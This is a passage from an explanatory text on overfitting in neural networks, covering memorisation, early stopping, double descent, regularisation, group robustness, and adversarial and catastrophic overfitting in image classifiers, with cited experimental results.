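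Shuffling the labels is more useful as a check on the whole procedure. If developers shuffle them before any other processing, accuracy on held-out data should drop to chance. A clearly better score means that held-out labels have reached the model, a form of data leakage.

A milder version of this experiment corrupts only some of the labels and measures how much the accuracy changes. With large networks, the training accuracy may not change. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of corrupted labels from none to all, and their networks fitted the training set perfectly every time. The test error, however, rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing.

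### Leaving examples out

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation one example at a time. The memorisation score of example i is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

A typical picture of a bee scores near zero because the network can learn to recognise it from the other pictures of bees, whereas a mislabelled picture scores near one because the network predicts the wrong label only if it was trained on that picture with that label.

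A picture's score is how much more often networks classify it correctly when they have trained on it than when they have not. If the two rates are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.80. Measuring this directly would take about 100 training runs for each picture, or five million runs for 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. About 2,800 of the networks trained on any given picture and about 1,200 did not, so the same runs gave a score for every picture.

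Memorisation was common, and 18,099 of the CIFAR-100 pictures had memorisation scores above 0.25. It also helped test accuracy. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures scored at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of randomly chosen pictures were removed.

Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the large share of unusual pictures in such datasets. If the training set has only one picture of a bobsled from a strange angle, a network has to memorise it to recognise a similar picture later. A high score therefore means an example is worth inspecting, but doesn't show whether it is a labelling mistake or a rare and valuable case.

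### A classifier for training histories

The methods so far need extra training runs or a person to interpret a plot. Li, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check*, tried to automate the interpretation of learning curves. They trained 12 small network designs on 36 versions of standard datasets for 1,000 epochs each, producing 432 training histories. Two of the researchers labelled the histories by eye and dropped 13 they could not agree on or classify, leaving 44 overfitted and 375 others. They then trained classifiers on the validation-loss curves. One of the best compares a new curve with the labelled ones, stretching the time axis to line up similar shapes.

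To test their classifier on independent data, Li and colleagues collected 40 training histories from four published papers whose authors had stated whether each model overfitted. The classifier reached an average F-score of 0.91. The F-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of overfitted models detected. The best simple alternative, which checks whether the training and validation losses rise and fall together, scored 0.86.

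The classifier judged only two more of the 40 curves correctly than the simple check did. It found 26 of the 29 overfitted models and raised no false alarms among the other 11, while the simple check found 25 and raised one. Of the 29 overfitted curves, 27 came from papers on adversarial training, where the characteristic fault is robust overfitting, so the test provides very little evidence about ordinary overfitting in, for example, a sepsis model. Li and colleagues also note that a training history may look healthy if information has leaked between the data sets.

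*When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) tested whether a network's history helps forecast how it will respond to further training. On six test histories, a forecast from the network's current state had an error of 1.33, compared with 1.64 for one based on its history. The history-based forecaster had apparently overfitted the 24 histories it was trained on. Six test cases are also too few to detect anything but large gains, and detecting a 10% improvement would take about 200 or more.

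### Early stopping

Developers can also use the validation curve to decide when to end training. The usual rule has a setting called patience, the number of epochs without improvement they allow before stopping.

1. After each epoch, measure the validation loss.
2. If it is lower than the best so far, save the weights and set a counter to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop and restore the saved weights.

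Suppose the validation losses are 0.42, 0.35, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.39, and the patience is 3. The loss is lowest at epoch 3 and doesn't improve on that in the next three epochs, so training stops after epoch 6 and the developers keep the weights from epoch 3. They would miss any later improvement, such as a loss of 0.30 at epoch 7.

Li and colleagues also used their classifier to decide when to stop training. Using the latest 40 epochs, it stopped a median of 27 epochs after the best one, compared with 40 for ordinary early stopping with a patience of 40. This saved computing time, and average accuracy was the same. With a patience above 80, ordinary early stopping found the best epoch in almost every case.

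The benefit of early stopping varies a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet without any regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% but fell to 59.8% by the end of training, so stopping early could have helped. They found no benefit on CIFAR-10. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared early stopping with training for a fixed 300 iterations, using two networks that predict patient survival. On the one dataset tested, early stopping generally made predictions worse.

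Choosing what to monitor is part of the difficulty. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs and recorded every version. One of their performance measures was macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. For each run, they calculated the shortfall, meaning how far the version chosen by a stopping rule fell below the best test score reached at any point in the run. The table gives the shortfall that only one run in 20 exceeded, for networks trained on the logarithmic loss.

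| Quantity monitored on the validation set | Full run, best version chosen afterwards | Training stopped with a patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |

Macro-F1 was the better measure for choosing a version after a full run but the worse one for deciding when to stop, probably because it changes only when a prediction flips from one class to another. It can stay flat for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, and a tie doesn't count as progress under the stopping rule. Developers who care about rare classes could therefore use a long patience, or complete the run, and then choose the version by macro-F1.

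Validation results can also trigger a repair instead of stopping training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a guard for adversarial training that replaces the model's weights with a reference set when validation accuracy under attack drops more than 8 points below its best. The guard allows at most five resets. Without that limit, it reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs on one basic training method, so the resets had not removed the cause of the drops.

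### When error rises and then falls again

Validation loss sometimes falls again after it has started to rise, contrary to the assumption behind early stopping. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls a second time as the model gets bigger or trains for longer. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates both forms with image networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the training labels deliberately made wrong.

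The peak occurs where a model is only just able to fit its training set. Linear regression shows why, and there the error has an exact formula. Take d inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, n training examples, true weights β and noise of variance σ² in the labels. If several settings of the weights fit the data exactly, choose the one with the smallest weights. The expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is

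(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n − 1) for n < d − 1

σ²d/(n − d − 1) for n > d + 1

With 100 inputs, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the error changes as follows.

| Training examples | Error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 2.6 |
| 98 | 24.5 |
| 110 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0.25 |

Going from 50 training examples to 90 more than triples the error. With 50 examples, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the set with the smallest weights is fairly harmless. Near 100 examples, there is almost no freedom in choosing the weights, so the model can fit the noise in the labels only if some weights are enormous. With 200 examples, no set of weights can fit all the noise, and the noise largely averages out. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect.

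Double descent also occurs in models other than neural networks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work published about three decades before it became well known. It doesn't always appear, and *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that wrong labels make the peak in test error stronger. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2019 experiments on deep networks, and early stopping made the peak less pronounced. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that routine precautions like early stopping may be why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

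In practice, double descent matters mainly for medium-sized models trained for a long time on noisy labels. A team that adds 10,000 records and sees its test error rise should try a larger model, stronger regularisation or early stopping before blaming the new records.

Grokking is a more extreme delay. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small artificial datasets generated by mathematical rules. Some networks fitted the training examples while performing at chance on new ones, then rose to perfect accuracy on new examples long afterwards. The smaller the dataset, the more training this took. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked the delay to the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the artificial data where others first observed it.

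Waiting for a late improvement in test accuracy is risky because it may not last. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small digit classifier for ten million steps. Its test accuracy started to climb after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about one million and then collapsed, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. A penalty on large weights reduced the collapse.

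Prakash and Martin propose a warning sign of overfitting that requires no data. They shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix and look for eigenvalues far larger than a random matrix should have. The number of these outliers grew as accuracy collapsed. Because they tested only two small models, and Martin develops the software they used, the method needs independent tests before anyone relies on it for a safety function.

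### Weight decay, dropout and augmentation

Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, and the training step becomes

w_new = (1 − ηλ)w_old − η∇L(w_old)

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep increasing it. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.0005, a weight that received no updates from the data would halve in about 14,000 steps. Dropout switches off random units, so no unit can depend on particular others being present. Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped or brightened pictures, and keeps their labels. The alteration must not change the right answer, as mirroring a "turn left" sign would.

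Zhang and colleagues switched these methods on and off while keeping the network and the data the same. The table gives test accuracy.

| Network and data | No regularisation | Weight decay only | Augmentation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 86.03% | 89.31% | 89.05% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 77.36% | 79.66% | 81.22% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 53.35% | not tested | not tested |
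| Large Inception, ImageNet | 59.80% | 67.18% | 72.95% | 77.84% (with dropout) |

Augmentation helped more than weight decay in every direct comparison. Weight decay changed the small Inception network's score by only 0.3 points, which is within the chance variation of a test on 10,000 pictures. On ImageNet, augmentation, weight decay and dropout together added 18 points. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because the researchers added it to augmentation at the same time as weight decay.

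The choice of network mattered even more than regularisation. Without any regularisation, the small Inception network beat the regularised fully connected one by 32 percentage points in test accuracy, although both fitted their training pictures perfectly. Regularisation did not prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the large Inception network still fitted 91% of the random labels on ImageNet.

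The gains on ImageNet are good evidence that augmentation reduces overfitting. But the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the gains don't show that augmentation would help a pedestrian detector in fog.

### Ensembles and better data

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them. If each of M models has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

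ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Averaging five models with a correlation of 0.3 leaves 44% of the variance of one model, but with a correlation of 0.9 it leaves 92%. Models trained on the same pictures tend to share mistakes. Five copies of the detector that learned to rely on shadows, each trained from a different random start, would probably all fail under cloud.

Some ensemble methods may also reduce the overfitting of each member. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) used random sampling to generate new versions of trained networks. At first the training loss rose while the validation loss stayed about the same, and the final test results improved. The researchers interpret this as the networks moving away from solutions that fitted the training data too closely, but they noticed the effect during experiments designed for other purposes.

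Collecting more data is the most direct remedy for overfitting, and developers can check whether it still helps by training identical networks on samples of increasing size. *Determining star formation histories and age-metallicity relations with convolutional neural networks* (2026) did this with 20,000 to 165,000 simulated observations of stars. The loss fell steadily until about 125,000 examples and then levelled off. A flat curve means that more examples from the same simulator would add little, but it doesn't show how well the simulator matches a real telescope.

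Correcting wrong labels helps too, since test error rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues corrupted more labels. It is safer for people to check examples with high memorisation scores and correct any wrong labels than to delete all of those examples, because Feldman and Zhang found that the scores don't separate wrong labels from rare cases. A pedestrian detector's highest-scoring pictures might include both a lamp post labelled "pedestrian" and the only wheelchair user in the dataset.

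### Overfitting in rare groups

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no errors on its training pictures. It is then tested on new pictures, 95% taken by day and 5% on rainy nights, and makes errors on 2% of the daytime pictures and 40% of the rainy-night ones. The overall generalisation gap is a modest-looking 3.9 percentage points, but the gap for rainy nights is 40 points because the detector learned a pattern for daytime pictures and memorised the few rainy-night pictures in its training set.

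Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that ordinary regularisation could make this worse. They removed from CIFAR-100's training set the memorised pictures that had most helped models classify particular test pictures. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test pictures concerned fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. A large fall was expected because the researchers had picked those 888 for their dependence on the removed examples, but they accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. Feldman and Zhang infer that any technique that limits memorisation, including model compression, will harm under-represented groups most.

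One response is to change what training minimises. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over w: max over groups g of L_g(w)

Training large networks to minimize the worst group's loss did little by itself. A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group, including the worst one, so there is little left to correct. When Sagawa and colleagues used much stronger weight decay than usual, or stopped training early, the network could no longer fit every training example. With this objective, accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

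This is compatible with Feldman and Zhang. If training minimises the average loss, a network that cannot fit every example will tend to fail on the rare ones first, because they contribute least to the average. If training minimises the worst group's loss, failing on those examples no longer helps to reduce that loss.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found a remedy that takes less compute, described in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They retrained only the last layer of a trained network, which turns the network's internal features into a decision, using a small set of held-out data with balanced groups. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. The networks had apparently learned useful features, such as the shape of a bird, but had given too much weight to misleading ones, such as the water behind it.

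However, retraining the last layer is unlikely to remove memorisation. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer on each of their random samples, 38 CIFAR-100 pictures had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation was therefore in the earlier layers, which Kirichenko's method does not change. If a detector has memorised its few pictures of rainy nights without learning features that work on new ones, a new last layer will have no better features to use, and the developers will need more pictures of rainy nights.

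Both remedies also require someone to define the groups and collect labelled examples of each, so a detector balanced across sunny days and rainy nights may still fail in snow.

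## Experiments on training for robustness

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer under any small change to the input within a given range. It is the most thoroughly tested defence against adversarial examples, and it has its own two forms of overfitting.

### Why tiny changes can mislead a network

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the picture "truck" if the total is above zero. A person would hardly notice if every number changed by 3% of its range. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.017. If every change lowers the total, it falls by 0.92, about 55 times as far.

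Deep networks are more complicated than the simple model, but over short distances many of them behave enough like it for the same thing to happen. Tests with random noise can therefore miss the changes that an attacker would find.

### Training on the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

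minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here δ is the change to the picture. For CIFAR-10, the limit is usually that each colour value may change by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the unchanged picture, but this formula minimises the highest loss that any change within the limit can produce. Training alternates between searching for the change that produces the highest loss and adjusting the model to reduce that loss.

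1. Take a batch of training pictures and search for the allowed change to each one that raises the loss most.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures, keeping the correct labels.
3. Repeat with the next batch, searching afresh because the weights have moved.

The search takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, staying within the limit throughout, but it may miss the true maximum. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The losses it reached were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack based on the same kind of slope information would do much better. If the loss is low for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed, but a search tests only some of those changes, and ruling out the rest requires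 a mathematical proof about the network.

Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of attacked test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust error is the share it misclassifies. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks, and 64% against attackers who had no access to the network. Their network for handwritten digits reached 89% against the strongest attacks. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures.

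### Robust overfitting

Too much adversarial training can make a model less robust on test data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on four image datasets and tracked robust error throughout. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% while robust error on the training images continued to fall. They found the same pattern, which they named robust overfitting, on all four datasets.

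| Dataset | Largest change to any colour value | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |

The ImageNet result is the least precise, because the error still varied by about 9 points over the last five epochs. When the limit applied to the overall size of a change instead of the change to each value, the rise ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet.

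These results cast doubt on several years of reported progress. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances ordinary error against robust error, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues ran plain adversarial training with the same network and test, kept the best version from the middle of the run, and got a robust error of 42.3%. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all the newer algorithms.

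Both sides of that comparison used the test set to choose the best version, which can make a result look too good. To check, the researchers held back 1,000 training pictures and used those to choose a version of a smaller network. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version chosen on the test set, so using the test set had made little difference. Developers who copy the method have to attack the validation pictures too, because the version with the best ordinary accuracy may come from well after the point in training when the network was most robust.

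### Why longer training does more harm here

Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping didn't help in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, even though their networks memorised the training set. In adversarial training on the same images, early stopping reduced robust error by 8 percentage points. Double descent doesn't explain this difference. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had lower robust error, consistent with double descent, but training for longer raised the error at every width they tested.

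The limit on how much each picture can be changed affects how severe robust overfitting is. An adversarially trained network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each picture instead of a single point, and the neighbourhood grows with the limit. In experiments in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), robust overfitting was mild at a limit of 2/255 and more severe at larger limits, up to 8/255.

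Wei and colleagues attribute the later rise in error to the loss of features that classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". On a picture of a car, they help to rule out "frog" but also raise the score for "truck", which increases the loss. Early in training, the benefit outweighs this penalty. Once the loss is low, the network can lower it further only by relying less on wheels and more on details found in one class, such as the shape of a car roof. In their main run, reliance on shared features increased until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had dropped sharply by the end of training at epoch 200.

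This would also explain why soft labels help. A soft label might mark a picture of a car as 90% "automobile" and 8% "truck" instead of 100% and 0%. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which soft labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Their own evidence comes mostly from comparing networks at their best and at the end of training, so it shows that the two changes occur together but not that one causes the other.

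Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to particular pictures. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks with six methods and counted the training pictures that all 60 misclassified under attack, even at their most robust point. The smallest design had 8,979 such pictures and the largest had 1,559. Larger networks can learn most of these pictures, so the labels are not the main problem. Because a small network cannot learn them, it lowers its training loss by memorising irrelevant noise in them.

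Soft labels usually come from a larger network that acts as a teacher, and a more robust teacher sometimes makes the smaller student less robust. According to Lee and Chung, this happens when the teacher is confident about pictures that the student cannot learn robustly, because the student then has to memorise them to match the teacher. They recommend choosing a teacher that is uncertain about those pictures. Their proof covers only a two-layer student that is designed to be unable to use the relevant feature, but their experiments on real pictures gave consistent results.

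### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training because it repeatedly searches for adversarial examples. Fast adversarial training reduces the compute by taking one large step in each search instead of several small ones, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks while remaining robust to the single-step attack.

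In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear case of catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the network's accuracy when it was most robust and at the end of training.

| Test | Most robust version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.69% | 80.80% |
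| Single-step attack, as in training | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| Ten-step attack | 26.01% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks) | 12.63% | 0.00% |

A developer who looked only at the top two rows would see gains of 26 and 42 points in a network that had lost all its robustness.

The collapse is also fast. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* measured one collapse every 25 batches and found that it took only 75. In a run measured every 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% from one measurement to the next, while ordinary accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The pictures the network had classified by the narrowest margins tended to fail earliest.

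Developers can detect the collapse by testing held-out pictures with a considerably stronger attack than the one they train on. A three-step attack was too weak, as the robust accuracy measured with it rose to 86% during the same collapse. Testing at the end of each epoch can catch the failure only after it has happened, so developers also need saved weights to go back to.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) provides an earlier warning by comparing the slope of the loss before and after the single step. The two directions agree if the loss surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped and diverge if it has become sharply curved. Training computes both slopes anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. In the run the paper illustrates, agreement began to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies against weak and strong attacks visibly separated about 50 batches later.

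### Three explanations for the collapse

Teymourian and colleagues argue that the network overfits to one size of change. They took a collapsed network trained with steps of 8/255 and tested it with single steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to handle changes of roughly the size used in training, but not smaller ones. They therefore vary the step size during training, allowing larger steps where the loss surface is close to linear. They report that this prevented collapse on every dataset and network they tried, with the same settings throughout.

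Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network and later triggers with a particular pattern. In their account, the single-step change comes to contain a pattern that reveals the correct class, so the network can use that pattern and no longer has to resist the change. Retraining a collapsed network on unaltered images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to recur. Penalizing weights that were far from their layer's average kept training stable.

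*Weight Drift* locates the failure in the weights. Its experiments followed a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Because the training loss barely changes, training has almost no tendency to reverse this drift.

The explanations concern different parts of the same process and may all be correct. Only the evidence for weight drift shows that the training loss cannot serve as a warning sign. It also shows that a flat training loss around a set of weights does not guarantee robustness, although researchers often look for flat regions as a sign that a network will do well on new data.

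### Comparing the remedies

Rice and colleagues tested common remedies for overfitting on one small network, using the best setting they found for each. Cutout hides a patch of each training picture, and mixup blends two pictures and their labels. The table gives robust test error on CIFAR-10.

| Method | At the end of training | At the best point |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.9% | 46.7% |
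| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Weight decay | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra unlabelled pictures | 47.1% | 40.2% |

No method run to the end of training beat early stopping. Combining weight decay, cutout or mixup with early stopping lowered the error by at most half a percentage point. Only extra data helped more. The researchers added 500,000 pictures, ten times the size of the original training set, and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. This lowered the error to 40.2%, but only at the best point in training, because late in training the error varied widely from one epoch to the next.

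Averaging the weights is a cheaper remedy. After each batch, the average moves slightly towards the current weights:

average_new = 0.9995 × average_old + 0.0005 × w

At this rate, 75 batches contribute less than 4% of the average, so a sudden collapse hardly affects it. In the collapse that *Weight Drift* tracked, the averaged network kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46%. The guard described earlier, which resets the weights when validation accuracy under attack drops, uses this average as its reference weights. It was tested on a base method that collapsed in half its runs. With the guard, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. On CIFAR-100, the result was 27.15%, 0.25 points above a multi-step method, with about half the computation. Resetting did not work for the simplest form of single-step training, where the average eventually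 drifts as well.

Another approach is to flatten the loss with respect to changes in the picture. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the loss on an attacked picture with an upper limit on it:

ℓ(z) + (z′ − z)·∇ℓ(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

Here z is the network's class scores for the original picture, and z′ is its scores for the attacked one. The last two terms penalise attacks that move the scores, especially in a direction that raises the loss. You and Lee report that this improved several fast methods and made the loss surface smoother. They think the smoothing probably caused the improvement, but their measurements don't establish that.

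### Why weak tests flattered early defences

A collapsed network is an accidental example of gradient masking. Most attacks follow the slope of the loss, so they can fail when that slope is useless, even if the network still gets nearby pictures wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from recently accepted papers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

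For one of the collapsed networks that Zhao and colleagues tested, measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. The network's ordinary accuracy was 88.07%, and its accuracy under the single-step attack was 80.03%, so a developer who ran only that attack would have reported a strong defence. Accuracy fell to 11.40%, 6.75% and 3.74% under attacks of 10, 20 and 50 steps, and to 0.08% under AutoAttack.

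AutoAttack fixes its own settings, so a defence's developers cannot choose a weak test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to compare models and excludes some types of defence that only obstruct the attack's search for adversarial inputs. It also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained with a better attack. MeanSparse, an addition to an already trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the highest score among the leading entries. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the figure to 73.10%, which put it in second place.

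Automated checks may catch some cases of masking earlier. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have the problem. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be only slightly above 60%. Developers would also still need someone to design an attack for their particular defence.

### How much ordinary accuracy robustness costs

On 2 April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers had used an additional 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. On CIFAR-100 the next day, the leading model had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and an ordinary accuracy of 75.22%. The robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a large improvement on the 46% reached in 2017, particularly as AutoAttack is a harder test. However, with changes of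 3% or less, the best model is still wrong on more than a quarter of small, simple pictures.

How much ordinary accuracy a robust network seems to lose depends on the network it is compared with. The best ordinary networks exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, and robust networks seem to score several points lower. A robust network may fall well below the best classifier of its year but only slightly below an ordinary network of the same design. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with both kinds of reference.

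Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust must lower its ordinary accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which it must. In one version of the task, each example has one strong clue, either +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also has 100 weak clues, each of which averages +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that averages the weak clues is 99.9% accurate. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.6 can reverse the weak clues' averages for the two classes, which reduces that model's accuracy to 0.1%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong clue, so a model that uses only that clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The researchers proved that, with these numbers, any model that is 99% accurate without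 an attack is at most 19% accurate against this attacker.

The proof leaves open whether real pictures resemble this task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, measured the distance between CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes. Even the closest pair differed by about 21% of the range in at least one colour value. Changing the colour values in both pictures by up to 3% of the range cannot make them identical, so some function must classify all these pictures correctly and robustly. Finding one that also works on new pictures is much harder.

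Some of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from how developers train for robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the CIFAR-10 training pictures that a network classified correctly but could misclassify after a change of only 0.8/255. When they reduced the attacks on these pictures from full strength to that size during training, robust accuracy hardly changed and ordinary accuracy improved. Reducing the attacks on the other pictures did lower robustness.

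For now, developers still have to choose between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness to attack. Suppose adversarial training raises a pedestrian detector's ordinary error from 2% to 6%. The detector would then miss three times as many people on normal journeys, in exchange for protection from an attack that might never happen. The same tradeoff could be worthwhile for a filter that screens requests to a language model, because people try to defeat such filters every day.

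### From attacks to weather

Fog can change every pixel by far more than 8/255, so adversarial training makes no promise about it. Researchers test for ordinary disturbances with corruption benchmarks. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 simulated disturbances, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet's validation pictures at five levels of severity. For each disturbance c, a network's score is its total error over the five levels s, relative to that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

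CE_c = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

If a network's errors in fog add up to 220 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 400, the network's score for fog is 55%. The main result is the average of these scores over all 15 disturbances.

Data augmentation can lower this error considerably. AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2020) applies several random chains of simple operations to a picture, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network if its predictions differ between versions of the same picture. On CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent benchmark for small pictures, AugMix reduced the average error from about 28% to 12%. The researchers left out operations that resembled the test disturbances, so that the network was not trained on what it would be tested on.

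Training can improve a model's average robustness and still make it worse in the condition that matters most. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training and training with random noise both helped networks cope with noise and many kinds of blur, but made them worse in simulated fog and at low contrast. Their explanation is that such training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark. This helps with noise, which mostly damages fine detail, but hurts in fog, which damages the broad patterns. Adversarial training could therefore make a pedestrian detector more dangerous in fog.

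*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the ImageNet-C disturbances to standard detection datasets, including one of driving scenes. Detectors retained only 30% to 60% of their original performance. Repainting the training pictures in the styles of different artworks, which keeps shapes but changes textures, recovered a substantial part of the loss.

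These weather effects were all simulated, and evidence is mixed on whether such gains carry over to real disturbances. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that artificial augmentation could also reduce errors on photographs with real blur. But no method they tested helped consistently across all the real changes they examined, which included differences in camera and location.

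Blur is relatively easy to simulate because it happens inside the camera, whereas rain also changes the scene. A filter can draw streaks across a picture taken on a dry day, but it won't add headlight reflections on the road or an umbrella that hides a pedestrian's face. Simulated rain is an easy way for developers to find weaknesses, but they need pictures taken in real rain to estimate how often a detector will miss people in those conditions.

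## Proving properties of a trained network

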